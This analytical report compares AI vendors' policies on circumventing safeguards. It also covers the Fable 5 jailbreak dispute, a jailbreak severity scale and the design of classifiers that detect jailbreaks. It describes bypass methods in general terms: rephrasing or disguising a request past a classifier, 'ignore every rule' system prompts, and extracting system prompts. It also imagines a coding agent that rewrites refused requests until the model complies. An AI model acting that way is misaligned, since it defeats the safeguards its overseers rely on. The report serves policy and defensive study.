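OpenAI's treatment of o1 in September 2024 shows how broadly a vendor can interpret "safeguards". The model, first released as o1-preview, reasoned at length before answering, but ChatGPT showed users only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI said it hid the full version after considering user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to be able to monitor the unedited reasoning. Within days, Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica, OpenAI emailed people who had tried to make the model reveal its reasoning, warning them about circumventing safeguards and threatening to end their access to the model. Some users said they had triggered a warning just by using the phrase "reasoning trace" in a prompt.

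None of this required a dangerous request. The restriction was partly related to safety, since OpenAI hoped to learn from the reasoning whether a model was trying to manipulate people. It also protected a trade secret, and users couldn't tell which purpose a warning served. If "safeguard" includes any limit a vendor wants to keep, asking a question out of curiosity can be a violation.

OpenAI's 2026 policy expressly forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning through unauthorized access, reverse engineering, or circumvention of safeguards", in a section on training other models. OpenAI's stated reason is that training another model on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the accompanying safeguards. The prohibition also covers people who do this work for someone else, even if they never train the resulting model. The policy improves on the earlier position because it names what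 OpenAI is protecting and lists the prohibited methods. Someone who asks a model to explain its answer has used none of those methods. But OpenAI doesn't define "protected reasoning", and its general ban on circumventing safeguards still applies.

Anthropic's usage policy doesn't mention hidden reasoning, although the company runs classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. To treat extraction as a violation, Anthropic would have to count the concealment as a "restriction" established within its products or, if the person wants the reasoning as training data, rely on its ban on unauthorised training.

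### Borderline acts

#### Rephrasing after a mistaken refusal

None of the policies directly addresses a user who asks for help with a bug in their own code, gets a refusal and then explains the request more fully. Anthropic comes closest to approving this, because its help page suggests editing a blocked message and trying again. OpenAI's three-word rule against circumvention doesn't expressly exempt a second attempt, but it would be strange to call this circumvention, since the user has given the safeguard more information.

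The harder case is a user who also wants something harmless but disguises the request to get it past the classifier instead of explaining it. Anthropic's 2024 wording did not forbid this. Under the current wording, the user has intentionally bypassed a guardrail, and the fact that the request was harmless can only affect the penalty. Anthropic has a reason to want this rule, because a disguise that works for a harmless request may also work for an attack, and reviewers can't be sure what a user intends. Yet the user has only got around a mistaken block, and in some cases one the vendor knowingly accepted in order to catch more harmful requests. A warning that points to the appeal or access route seems about right, since a ban would punish someone the safeguard was never meant to stop.

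#### Writing a permissive system prompt

Developers can change many of a model's defaults, so a permissive system prompt is a bypass only if it asks for something the policy forbids. A drugs charity, for example, can tell a model to discuss doses frankly with adults who already use drugs. Groq states the test most directly, prohibiting customers from prompting models to act in a way that violates its policies. Google's example of "manipulating the model to contravene our policies" leads to the same test. The equivalent wording in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers downloadable medical models, is to "intentionally drive" the model to act against the policy.

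Some developers paste in a prompt, often copied from a forum, that tells the model all its rules are suspended, and then use the product to write marketing emails. Groq's rule applies to the prompt only if it calls for conduct that breaks a policy, which "ignore every rule" arguably does. Anthropic's rule is harder to apply if the model ignored the instruction. A reviewer would want to see what the developer requested next, and might ask them to remove the prompt.

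#### Lowering a setting that the vendor offers

Lowering a setting that the vendor offers isn't circumvention, for the same reason that switching off fallback isn't. Google's abuse monitoring page doesn't treat a looser safety filter as a violation. One of Mistral's principles is that users should be able to define and use controls suited to their own priorities. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) goes further and gives qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to models with reduced blocking classifiers.

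The content rules still apply at the lower setting. A developer who relaxes Google's filter and then generates phishing emails has broken the ban on phishing, and the setting is at most context. OpenAI's business terms also forbid customers to "configure the Services to avoid Usage Limits", so a customer can breach them with settings that are individually ordinary. Permission to change a setting covers only the controls the vendor offers. Someone who finds an undocumented parameter that switches off a filter can't claim that the vendor offered it merely because it worked. Anthropic's phrase "interfere with" and Meta's rule against enabling functions that Meta has disabled fit that case well.

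#### Extracting a system prompt

None of the policies mentions system prompts by name. OpenAI forbids individuals from trying to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services, including its models, algorithms and systems. OpenAI's own system prompt for ChatGPT might count as an underlying component. Another company's system prompt for a product built on OpenAI's models probably doesn't, because it's a component of that company's product.

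Anthropic's rule depends on whether the secrecy of a system prompt is a restriction "established within our products". If the developer told the model to keep the prompt confidential and the user tricked the model into revealing it, the user arguably bypassed a restriction. If nobody asked for confidentiality and the model just answered the question, there was no restriction to bypass. Even in the first case, a reviewer should ask what the prompt contained. The policies don't distinguish between people who read system prompts out of curiosity or to check how a product treats them and people who are looking for wording that will help with a later jailbreak.

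#### An agent that writes its own bypass

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to finish a job overnight. A model refuses one of the agent's requests, so the agent rewrites the request until the model complies, and the user finds out in the morning. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with its policy, including when those agents act through tools, browsers or connected systems. But its bypass clause applies only to people who act intentionally, and this user didn't intend to bypass anything. Anthropic doesn't explain how the two provisions interact.

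OpenAI's terms are stricter. They make an individual responsible for all activity under their account, and the ban on circumvention doesn't require intent, so OpenAI could hold the user responsible on the wording alone. OpenAI applies the ban on bypassing safety measures to "ChatGPT agent users", but that leaves open whether something the agent does on its own initiative counts as the user's act. Its rule on protected reasoning extends to work done "through someone acting on your behalf", but "someone" suggests a person. Groq says broadly that customers are responsible for actions based on its models, but its ban on circumvention requires intent, which leaves the same gap as in Anthropic's terms.

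The fairest way to fill this gap is to look at what the user knew and controlled. A user who told the agent to get the answer regardless of the model's response has effectively ordered the bypass. A user who gave an ordinary instruction becomes responsible only if they see what the agent is doing and let it continue. Vendors could add this rule to their policies in one sentence. The question will come up more often as agents take on longer jobs without supervision.

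#### Using several accounts

Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection, circumvent product guardrails or send similar inputs that violate its policy. It also forbids using another account, including someone else's, to get around a ban. Having two accounts is otherwise allowed, so a consultant can have a work account and a personal one but can't use one to continue activity that got the other suspended.

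Groq forbids customers from exceeding its limits by registering multiple accounts or by "orchestrating usage between multiple organizations". OpenAI's terms for individuals don't cap the number of accounts, but they forbid sharing credentials and circumventing rate limits. These rules mostly protect capacity and revenue. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* classifies rotating accounts to escape a personal quota as evading a provider's limits, and does the same for giving a false location to reach a region-restricted model. Someone who opens a second account for extra free messages has broken a rule about usage limits, not one about harmful output, and a reviewer's notes should make that clear.

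Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* tells users not to have agents create or manage multiple accounts to evade detection or bypass platform safeguards.

Anthropic bans coordinating malicious activity across accounts, and it can use that rule against someone who spreads a harmful project over several accounts. If the same person divides the project within one account, it isn't obvious that they have bypassed anything, so the bypass clauses may not apply. Anthropic then has a stronger case under its ban on the harmful project itself.

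#### Routing through a reseller

Anthropic forbids anyone except authorised resellers to resell or proxy access to Claude. The ban specifically includes services that send requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product or client is making them. OpenAI requires prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, but an application doesn't need approval merely because it uses those models to power its features. For example, a travel company doesn't need approval for an AI booking assistant, but a website that sells raw access to GPT models does. An internal gateway that sends a company's own traffic through its own keys looks acceptable under both policies, as long as it doesn't disguise anything.

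These rules are aimed at the person who runs the service, and it is less clear how they apply to customers. OpenAI forbids its business customers to buy or sell API keys, so a business that buys one is also in breach. Anthropic prohibits people from accessing Claude in violation of its rules on supported regions, which covers someone who uses a reseller to get round a regional restriction. But Anthropic's text doesn't make clear whether a customer in a supported country who paid a reseller in good faith is in breach. That customer's requests may be mixed with those of hundreds of strangers, and all these customers may lose access when the vendor closes the reseller's account.

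Mistral's usage policy does not cover products that run on its partners' infrastructure. Anyone who uses a Mistral model through a cloud company therefore has to check that company's terms.

#### Fiction with dark themes

By the test given earlier, a story about murder is a bypass only if it disguises a request for usable instructions. Its content can still break a vendor's rules, though, and vendors' rules on fiction differ.

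Anthropic has become more permissive about violent content. In 2024 it banned using its products to "promote, trivialize, or depict" graphic violence, and separately banned gory content inspired by real acts of violence. A serious novel about a massacre would probably have broken those rules. The current policy replaces "depict" with "glorify" and no longer mentions real events, so the same novel seems acceptable unless it celebrates the killing. However, Anthropic forbids sexually explicit content in any genre, and its ban on sexualising minors expressly covers fictional settings and roleplay.

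Google may make exceptions for artistic purposes, but the decision is Google's, and a writer can't know it before asking the model. OpenAI forbids sexual or violent roleplay involving minors, as well as sexual violence in general, and has no express provision for fiction. None of the vendors offers novelists the advance permission that security testers can apply for, so if the model refuses a scene, the writer can only explain the story and try again.

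## Grading a bypass: the Claude Fable 5 dispute and severity scales

Most vendors' terms forbid a bypass whether or not it causes harm, so they don't help a reviewer tell a trivial bypass from a dangerous one. The industry had no agreed way to make that distinction in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one bypass was. The dispute kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days and led Anthropic to draft a severity scale.

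### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then met White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved the decision soon after.

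The order, an export-control directive, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass.

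Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

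### What Amazon's researchers got from the model

Anthropic reported on 30 June that the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company's 12 June statement had mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and gave more detail. According to her description, quoted in Willison (2026), the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first but complied when they framed the work differently. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test patches.

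Those scripts may be what Anthropic called an exploit demonstration, since a common way to check a patch is to try the attack it should stop. The label matters because Anthropic counts fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, but exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Anthropic was therefore a little generous to itself in concluding that the bypass "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work".

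Anthropic's stronger argument was that weaker models could do the same tasks. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who had spoken to technical staff involved, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

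This is good evidence that the researchers obtained nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about how far the technique could go. Tests on code with known or planted flaws can check whether a model finds those flaws, but not whether the same technique would let Fable 5 find flaws that no other model can. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models. Testing that claim properly would require trying the technique on much harder code.

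The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That rate covers only one technique, not all attempts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so for those tasks the classifier may have mainly changed which model answered rather than what an attacker could learn.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, independently verified the 99 percent figure. Anthropic wrote only that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The department's own testers therefore praised the safeguards that were in place when it imposed the export controls.

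### Whether the bypass justified a recall

According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is probably true, but it is true of every model on the market and leaves out what an adversary would gain. The government didn't explain this later either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily.

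Unnamed people told Axios that Amazon was worried about Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a vulnerability. Security teams use them to understand and fix flaws, and attackers can use them as a starting point. Amazon had reasons both to raise the matter and to want it settled, since its cloud business sells access to Claude. It later joined Anthropic in drafting the severity framework.

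Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Its main objection was to the standard used to justify a recall. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass would, if that standard applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the premise is sound. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If any successful bypass justified a recall, every model would therefore be subject to recall.

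Security professionals sided with Anthropic in an open letter that Stamos led. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June, including the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal. The number later passed 100. The signatories told Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, SC Media reported. They also argued that the bypass enabled only secure code review, which nobody should treat as an offensive capability, and that defenders needed such tools to fix flaws before adversaries found them.

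The first of these arguments conflicts with Anthropic's own account, which describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If that's right, a bypass that gave access to all of Fable 5's ability would be serious, and the signatories' case depends on this bypass having given access to very little of it. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports the signatories on that point, but their description of the work as code review doesn't cover the exploit demonstration.

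Reports differ on whether Moussouris thought there was a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Techzine reports her as asserting that no jailbreak took place. It was a jailbreak by the usual definition, because the model refused and then did the work. Whether it was dangerous is a separate question, but much of the public argument conflated the two.

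### The publicly posted claims

Amazon's report alarmed the administration, and so did a claim by the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator to have broken Fable 5 within days of its release. The claim spread quickly, and the security writer Bruce Schneier presented it as fact in the title of his post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic contested it. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described all the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it as either entirely benign responses or minor findings that gave no uplift specific to Mythos.

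Public claims like this are hard to grade. A posted answer can show that the model produced it, but a reader also needs to know whether the answer is correct and whether a weaker model would have given it too. Some popular feats, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, don't count as cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent this and publishes those prompts itself. Several experts told the press that nobody had demonstrated access to the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials. This applied to both the posted claim and Amazon's.

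### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach into what its classifiers are supposed to block. The classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, to catch more of the harmful ones.

A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within that band, or sometimes an ambiguous request just beyond it. For example, the model might list the services on a public server, which free tools already do. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, such as writing a working exploit for a particular product. Anthropic usually rates these low to moderate in severity because the attacker can't do much else with them. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so the same technique might produce exploits, malware and ways of hiding from antivirus software.

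When Anthropic called the bypass "narrow" on 12 June, it meant only that the bypass wasn't universal. On 30 June it placed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in the minor category, which is less serious than "narrow harmful". Three of the five rows in Anthropic's diagram are kinds of jailbreak, and the other two show the size of the safety margin before any attack, although Resilient Cyber describes the scheme as having five tiers.

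At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported in July that the model's safeguards had also held in outside tests. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June, when the government forced Fable 5 off the market over something that looks much less serious. Officials may have had reasons they didn't publish, but without a shared measure of severity, nobody had a basis for asking them to explain the difference.

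### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The three categories describe what a jailbreak unblocks, but not how hard it is to use or how many people know about it. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale adds both. The company published an early draft at the start of July, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered it on the 3rd. The scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades.

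CJS has five levels: 0 (none, or "informational"), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Scanners, public exploit frameworks or weaker models do as much | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
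| Breadth of gain | On how many targets, tasks or attack types does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many distinct targets or attack types |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

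Anthropic considers expertise in hacking under capability gain and expertise in handling language models under ease of weaponisation. A jailbreak that only a very patient prompter can operate may still help a professional hacker a great deal. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If the model produces twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out, so the capability gain score goes down.

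The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however easy or famous the technique is. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level if they think the total understates the risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an output that is alarming in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other known ones.

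Adding the scores can produce strange rankings. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public technique that takes no effort and works on everything, but offers only a slight gain, would total 13. A secret technique that takes a lot of skilled work and gives expert-level help with one vulnerability would total 4. If that vulnerability is in software that hospitals everywhere depend on, the second technique should clearly rank higher, and the power to raise a level exists for cases like this.

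The zero rule has an even larger effect. If the effortless, public technique offered no capability gain, its other 12 points would not count and it would be rated CJS-0. Choosing between 0 and 1 for capability gain can therefore affect the rating more than any other judgement the assessor makes.

Anthropic and the government disagree largely over whether Amazon's finding scores zero on the first axis. If Anthropic's tests are a fair guide, the attacker gained nothing and the finding is CJS-0. An assessor who gave it even a 1 would have had to score the other axes too, and it would have earned points on all of them. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities and was simple to prompt, although the scripts took manual work. Newspapers had printed it by 15 June, so it would have received full marks for discoverability.

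A CJS level also describes a technique, not the person who used it. A critical jailbreak may come from a researcher who reports it responsibly, and a criminal may try a trivial one that fails. A reviewer deciding what to do about an account can use the level to judge how much harm was possible, but still has to consider the user's purpose and authorisation.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a vast number of Java programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on affected machines.

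In the first hypothetical case, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and has it find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. The capability gain is large, so the assessor moves on to the remaining axes. If the technique works only for this vulnerability, it scores nothing for breadth, which lowers the total. But Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find and critical flaw in widely used software as its example of an output severe enough to justify raising the level, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

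If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else had improved.

The example also shows that the rule against lowering a level has to apply within a single assessment. Otherwise, a jailbreak graded in 2021 would keep its high level permanently. Each score therefore needs a date. A few weeks after Log4Shell became public, an assessor would have found plenty of scanners that could detect it, while many companies were still installing the patch. The score would have fallen well before the danger had passed, because it measures what the model adds rather than how much damage the flaw can do.

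Discoverability can move a score the other way. A technique that one trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero on that axis, but it scores the maximum once somebody posts it online, so grading a jailbreak only when the report arrives isn't enough.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it grades capability gains, scope, and how easy jailbreaks are to deploy. These correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. Discoverability isn't on Ferreira's list, and the Forum may have dropped it or folded it into ease of deployment. It is also unclear from the list whether the Forum kept the zero rule and the ban on lowering a level. Until that is known, CJS levels can't be reliably converted into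 Forum ratings or treated as interchangeable with them.

The clearest change is in who backs the scale. In June, Anthropic named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as drafting partners. The Forum, which made the later proposal, also includes Meta and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). The company that reported the Fable 5 bypass and the company that played it down are both Forum members.

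### Objections to the scales

Resilient Cyber objects that a framework run by the companies it evaluates will lack credibility, as a software maker's scoring of its own flaws does. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers, makes a related complaint in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave writes that the developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest the severity, decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

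A published scale helps a little, because a vendor that disputes a finding has to say which axis it disputes, and an outsider can argue back. Anthropic named the weaker models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The rule against lowering a level stops a vendor from reducing an inconvenient total, but not from giving low scores on the axes in the first place. A vendor that scores capability gain at zero doesn't have to score anything else.

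The Forum's rival members can check each other's work, and Amazon has shown that one member will report another. But all six would benefit from a scale that makes jailbreaks look mild. Resilient Cyber would prefer that the scale be run by a body such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, then at version 0.8. The author helped to found that project and admits the bias. The project's founding members include NIST and the US National Security Agency, but also Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, so the move would reduce the vendors' influence without removing it. Having someone other than the vendor confirm any score of zero for capability gain would be a smaller change and would solve most of the problem. CAISI already tests Anthropic's safeguards and could do this.

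A shared scale also doesn't commit vendors to a timetable. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. That promise doesn't cover the ordinary findings that testers report all year, which are the subject of Gleave's complaint.

The problem of the moving baseline is harder to solve. As models improve, more of what a jailbreak unblocks will be available elsewhere, so its score will fall. The Frontier Model Forum discussed the same problem in an earlier report on the thresholds at which developers treat a model's capabilities as dangerous. It warned that a baseline that moves with the market may allow "risk creep", where each step looks small but the overall risk keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids that, but could hold back a careful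 developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

For vulnerability finding, Anthropic answers that defenders benefit from being able to find any flaw that attackers can already find with another model. That seems right when the other model is open-weight, because nobody can recall it. It is less convincing for a hosted model, because the vendor could still tighten its safeguards. If each company measures its jailbreaks against what the others allow, the jailbreaks can all score zero, and no company has a reason to tighten its safeguards first. An assessor could reduce the problem by recording which models set the baseline, whether anyone could still withdraw them, and what the score would have been against the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

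Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak poses different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent with access to a company's live systems. CVSS has the same weakness. It rates a flaw without considering where the software runs or whether anyone is attacking it, and US federal agencies have stopped using it to set their repair deadlines. Anthropic's scale is mostly for vendors discussing a technique with a government, and a general score is reasonable for that purpose. A company deploying the model must also assess what the model can reach, but Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

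Finally, Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity. Its breadth axis counts vulnerabilities and attack types, and its baseline consists of hacking tools. Its general questions, such as how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, could also apply to biological weapons. They would work badly for harms that don't depend on giving anyone a new ability. A jailbreak that makes a model produce sexual content about children, or abuse aimed at a particular person, may give users nothing they couldn't find or write themselves, and would then be "informational" on a scale whose lowest level is zero capability gain.

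## Detecting attempts during a conversation

A classifier that runs during a conversation has to detect a jailbreak while the model is still writing, whereas an assessor can spend days deciding how serious one is. The classifier also has to be cheap enough for the vendor to run on every request. Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it built such a system, in two papers a year apart, and OpenAI and Google have described similar ones. Most tests of these systems used written questions and answers, so they only partly cover coding agents.

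### Written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted list is there to limit over-refusal, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could easily block chemistry in general.

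A language model then turns the rules into training examples. These have to include harmful requests and answers as well as harmless ones, so Anthropic uses a model it trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Anthropic translates and rewords the examples, varies the system prompts and applies known jailbreak techniques to some of them. It also has a model invent new attacks, and it adds ordinary harmless text collected from contractors, not customers. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

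Anthropic used this material to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and learns to block forbidden requests. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer might get past the check on the output.

After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, given only the text so far. If this score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Because stopping is final, Sharma and colleagues found it better to train the classifier on the highest score so far than on the latest one. Suppose the scores for a harmless answer run 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In live use, a threshold of 0.5 would have cut the answer off at 0.7, before the score could fall. Training on the highest score penalises the classifier for that 0.7.

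Anthropic tested two versions of this system in different ways. It first invited 405 people, known as red-teamers, to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. They had to find one method that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic graded each answer by counting how many of the expected details it contained. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

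The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Anthropic trained a second version, for chemical weapons only, and ran automated tests on it with jailbreaks left out of its training data. The guarded model refused more than 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more compute. The second version faced only automated tests, not the long human attack used to test the prototype.

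### Judging the answer together with its question

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It first reads the prompt, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens, each time based on the whole conversation so far. The safeguards needed about 50 percent more compute as a result, because a larger classifier now had to read the answer as well.

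To reduce compute, Anthropic added a first classifier about a third of the size of the existing one. It checked all traffic and passed roughly a tenth of it to the larger classifier. The first check can be fairly inaccurate, because a false alarm only leads to a second check, which the user doesn't notice. But it still has to process every token, and in this arrangement it accounted for about 77 percent of the total compute.

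Anthropic then replaced the first stage with a linear probe. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and is about to write. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get one score. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. In the paper's worked example, a probe on a mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

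Training a probe to work during the answer is hard because the training labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations can open with the same chemistry lesson before one of them becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 percent throughout the shared opening, even though it is harmless in both. Anthropic instead gives each position in the text a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's score there. At the setting it used, a position with a score of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Training therefore penalizes the probe little for rating the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident alarm in a conversation that stays harmless. Anthropic also averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word can't set off an alarm.

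On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as the small separate classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the two worked better than either alone. They tended to make different mistakes, probably because the probe uses the model's internal state and the classifier uses the text. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier. The verdict combines both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

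The table shows Anthropic's comparison of the four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions. An answer is usable if it has at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
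| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The most convincing result is the lower cost. The final system costs 3.5 percent as much as the older classifiers, not 3.5 percent as much as running Claude, so it is very cheap. In a trial run in December 2025, the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sent about 5.5 percent of it to the second stage.

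The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older design. But when Anthropic reran the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new design, such as better training or a different threshold. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it.

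The evidence on security is encouraging but rests on small numbers. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities, but would turn up one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The results for universal jailbreaks are also encouraging. On the older system, red-teamers found four that got answers to every question, after an average of 27 hours' work each. They found one on the exchange classifier after 100 hours, and none on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They also found none on the two-classifier system, but experts outside the reward programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. All of these tests concerned CBRN weapons, so they can't show how well the cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic later put on Fable 5 perform.

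### OpenAI's pause and second check

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar combination, which OpenAI first used on GPT-5.6. For higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes. If they detect a warning pattern, the system pauses the text going to the user while a separate check examines the content. The answer then either resumes or ends. A user whose harmless question triggers this check should notice only a short delay.

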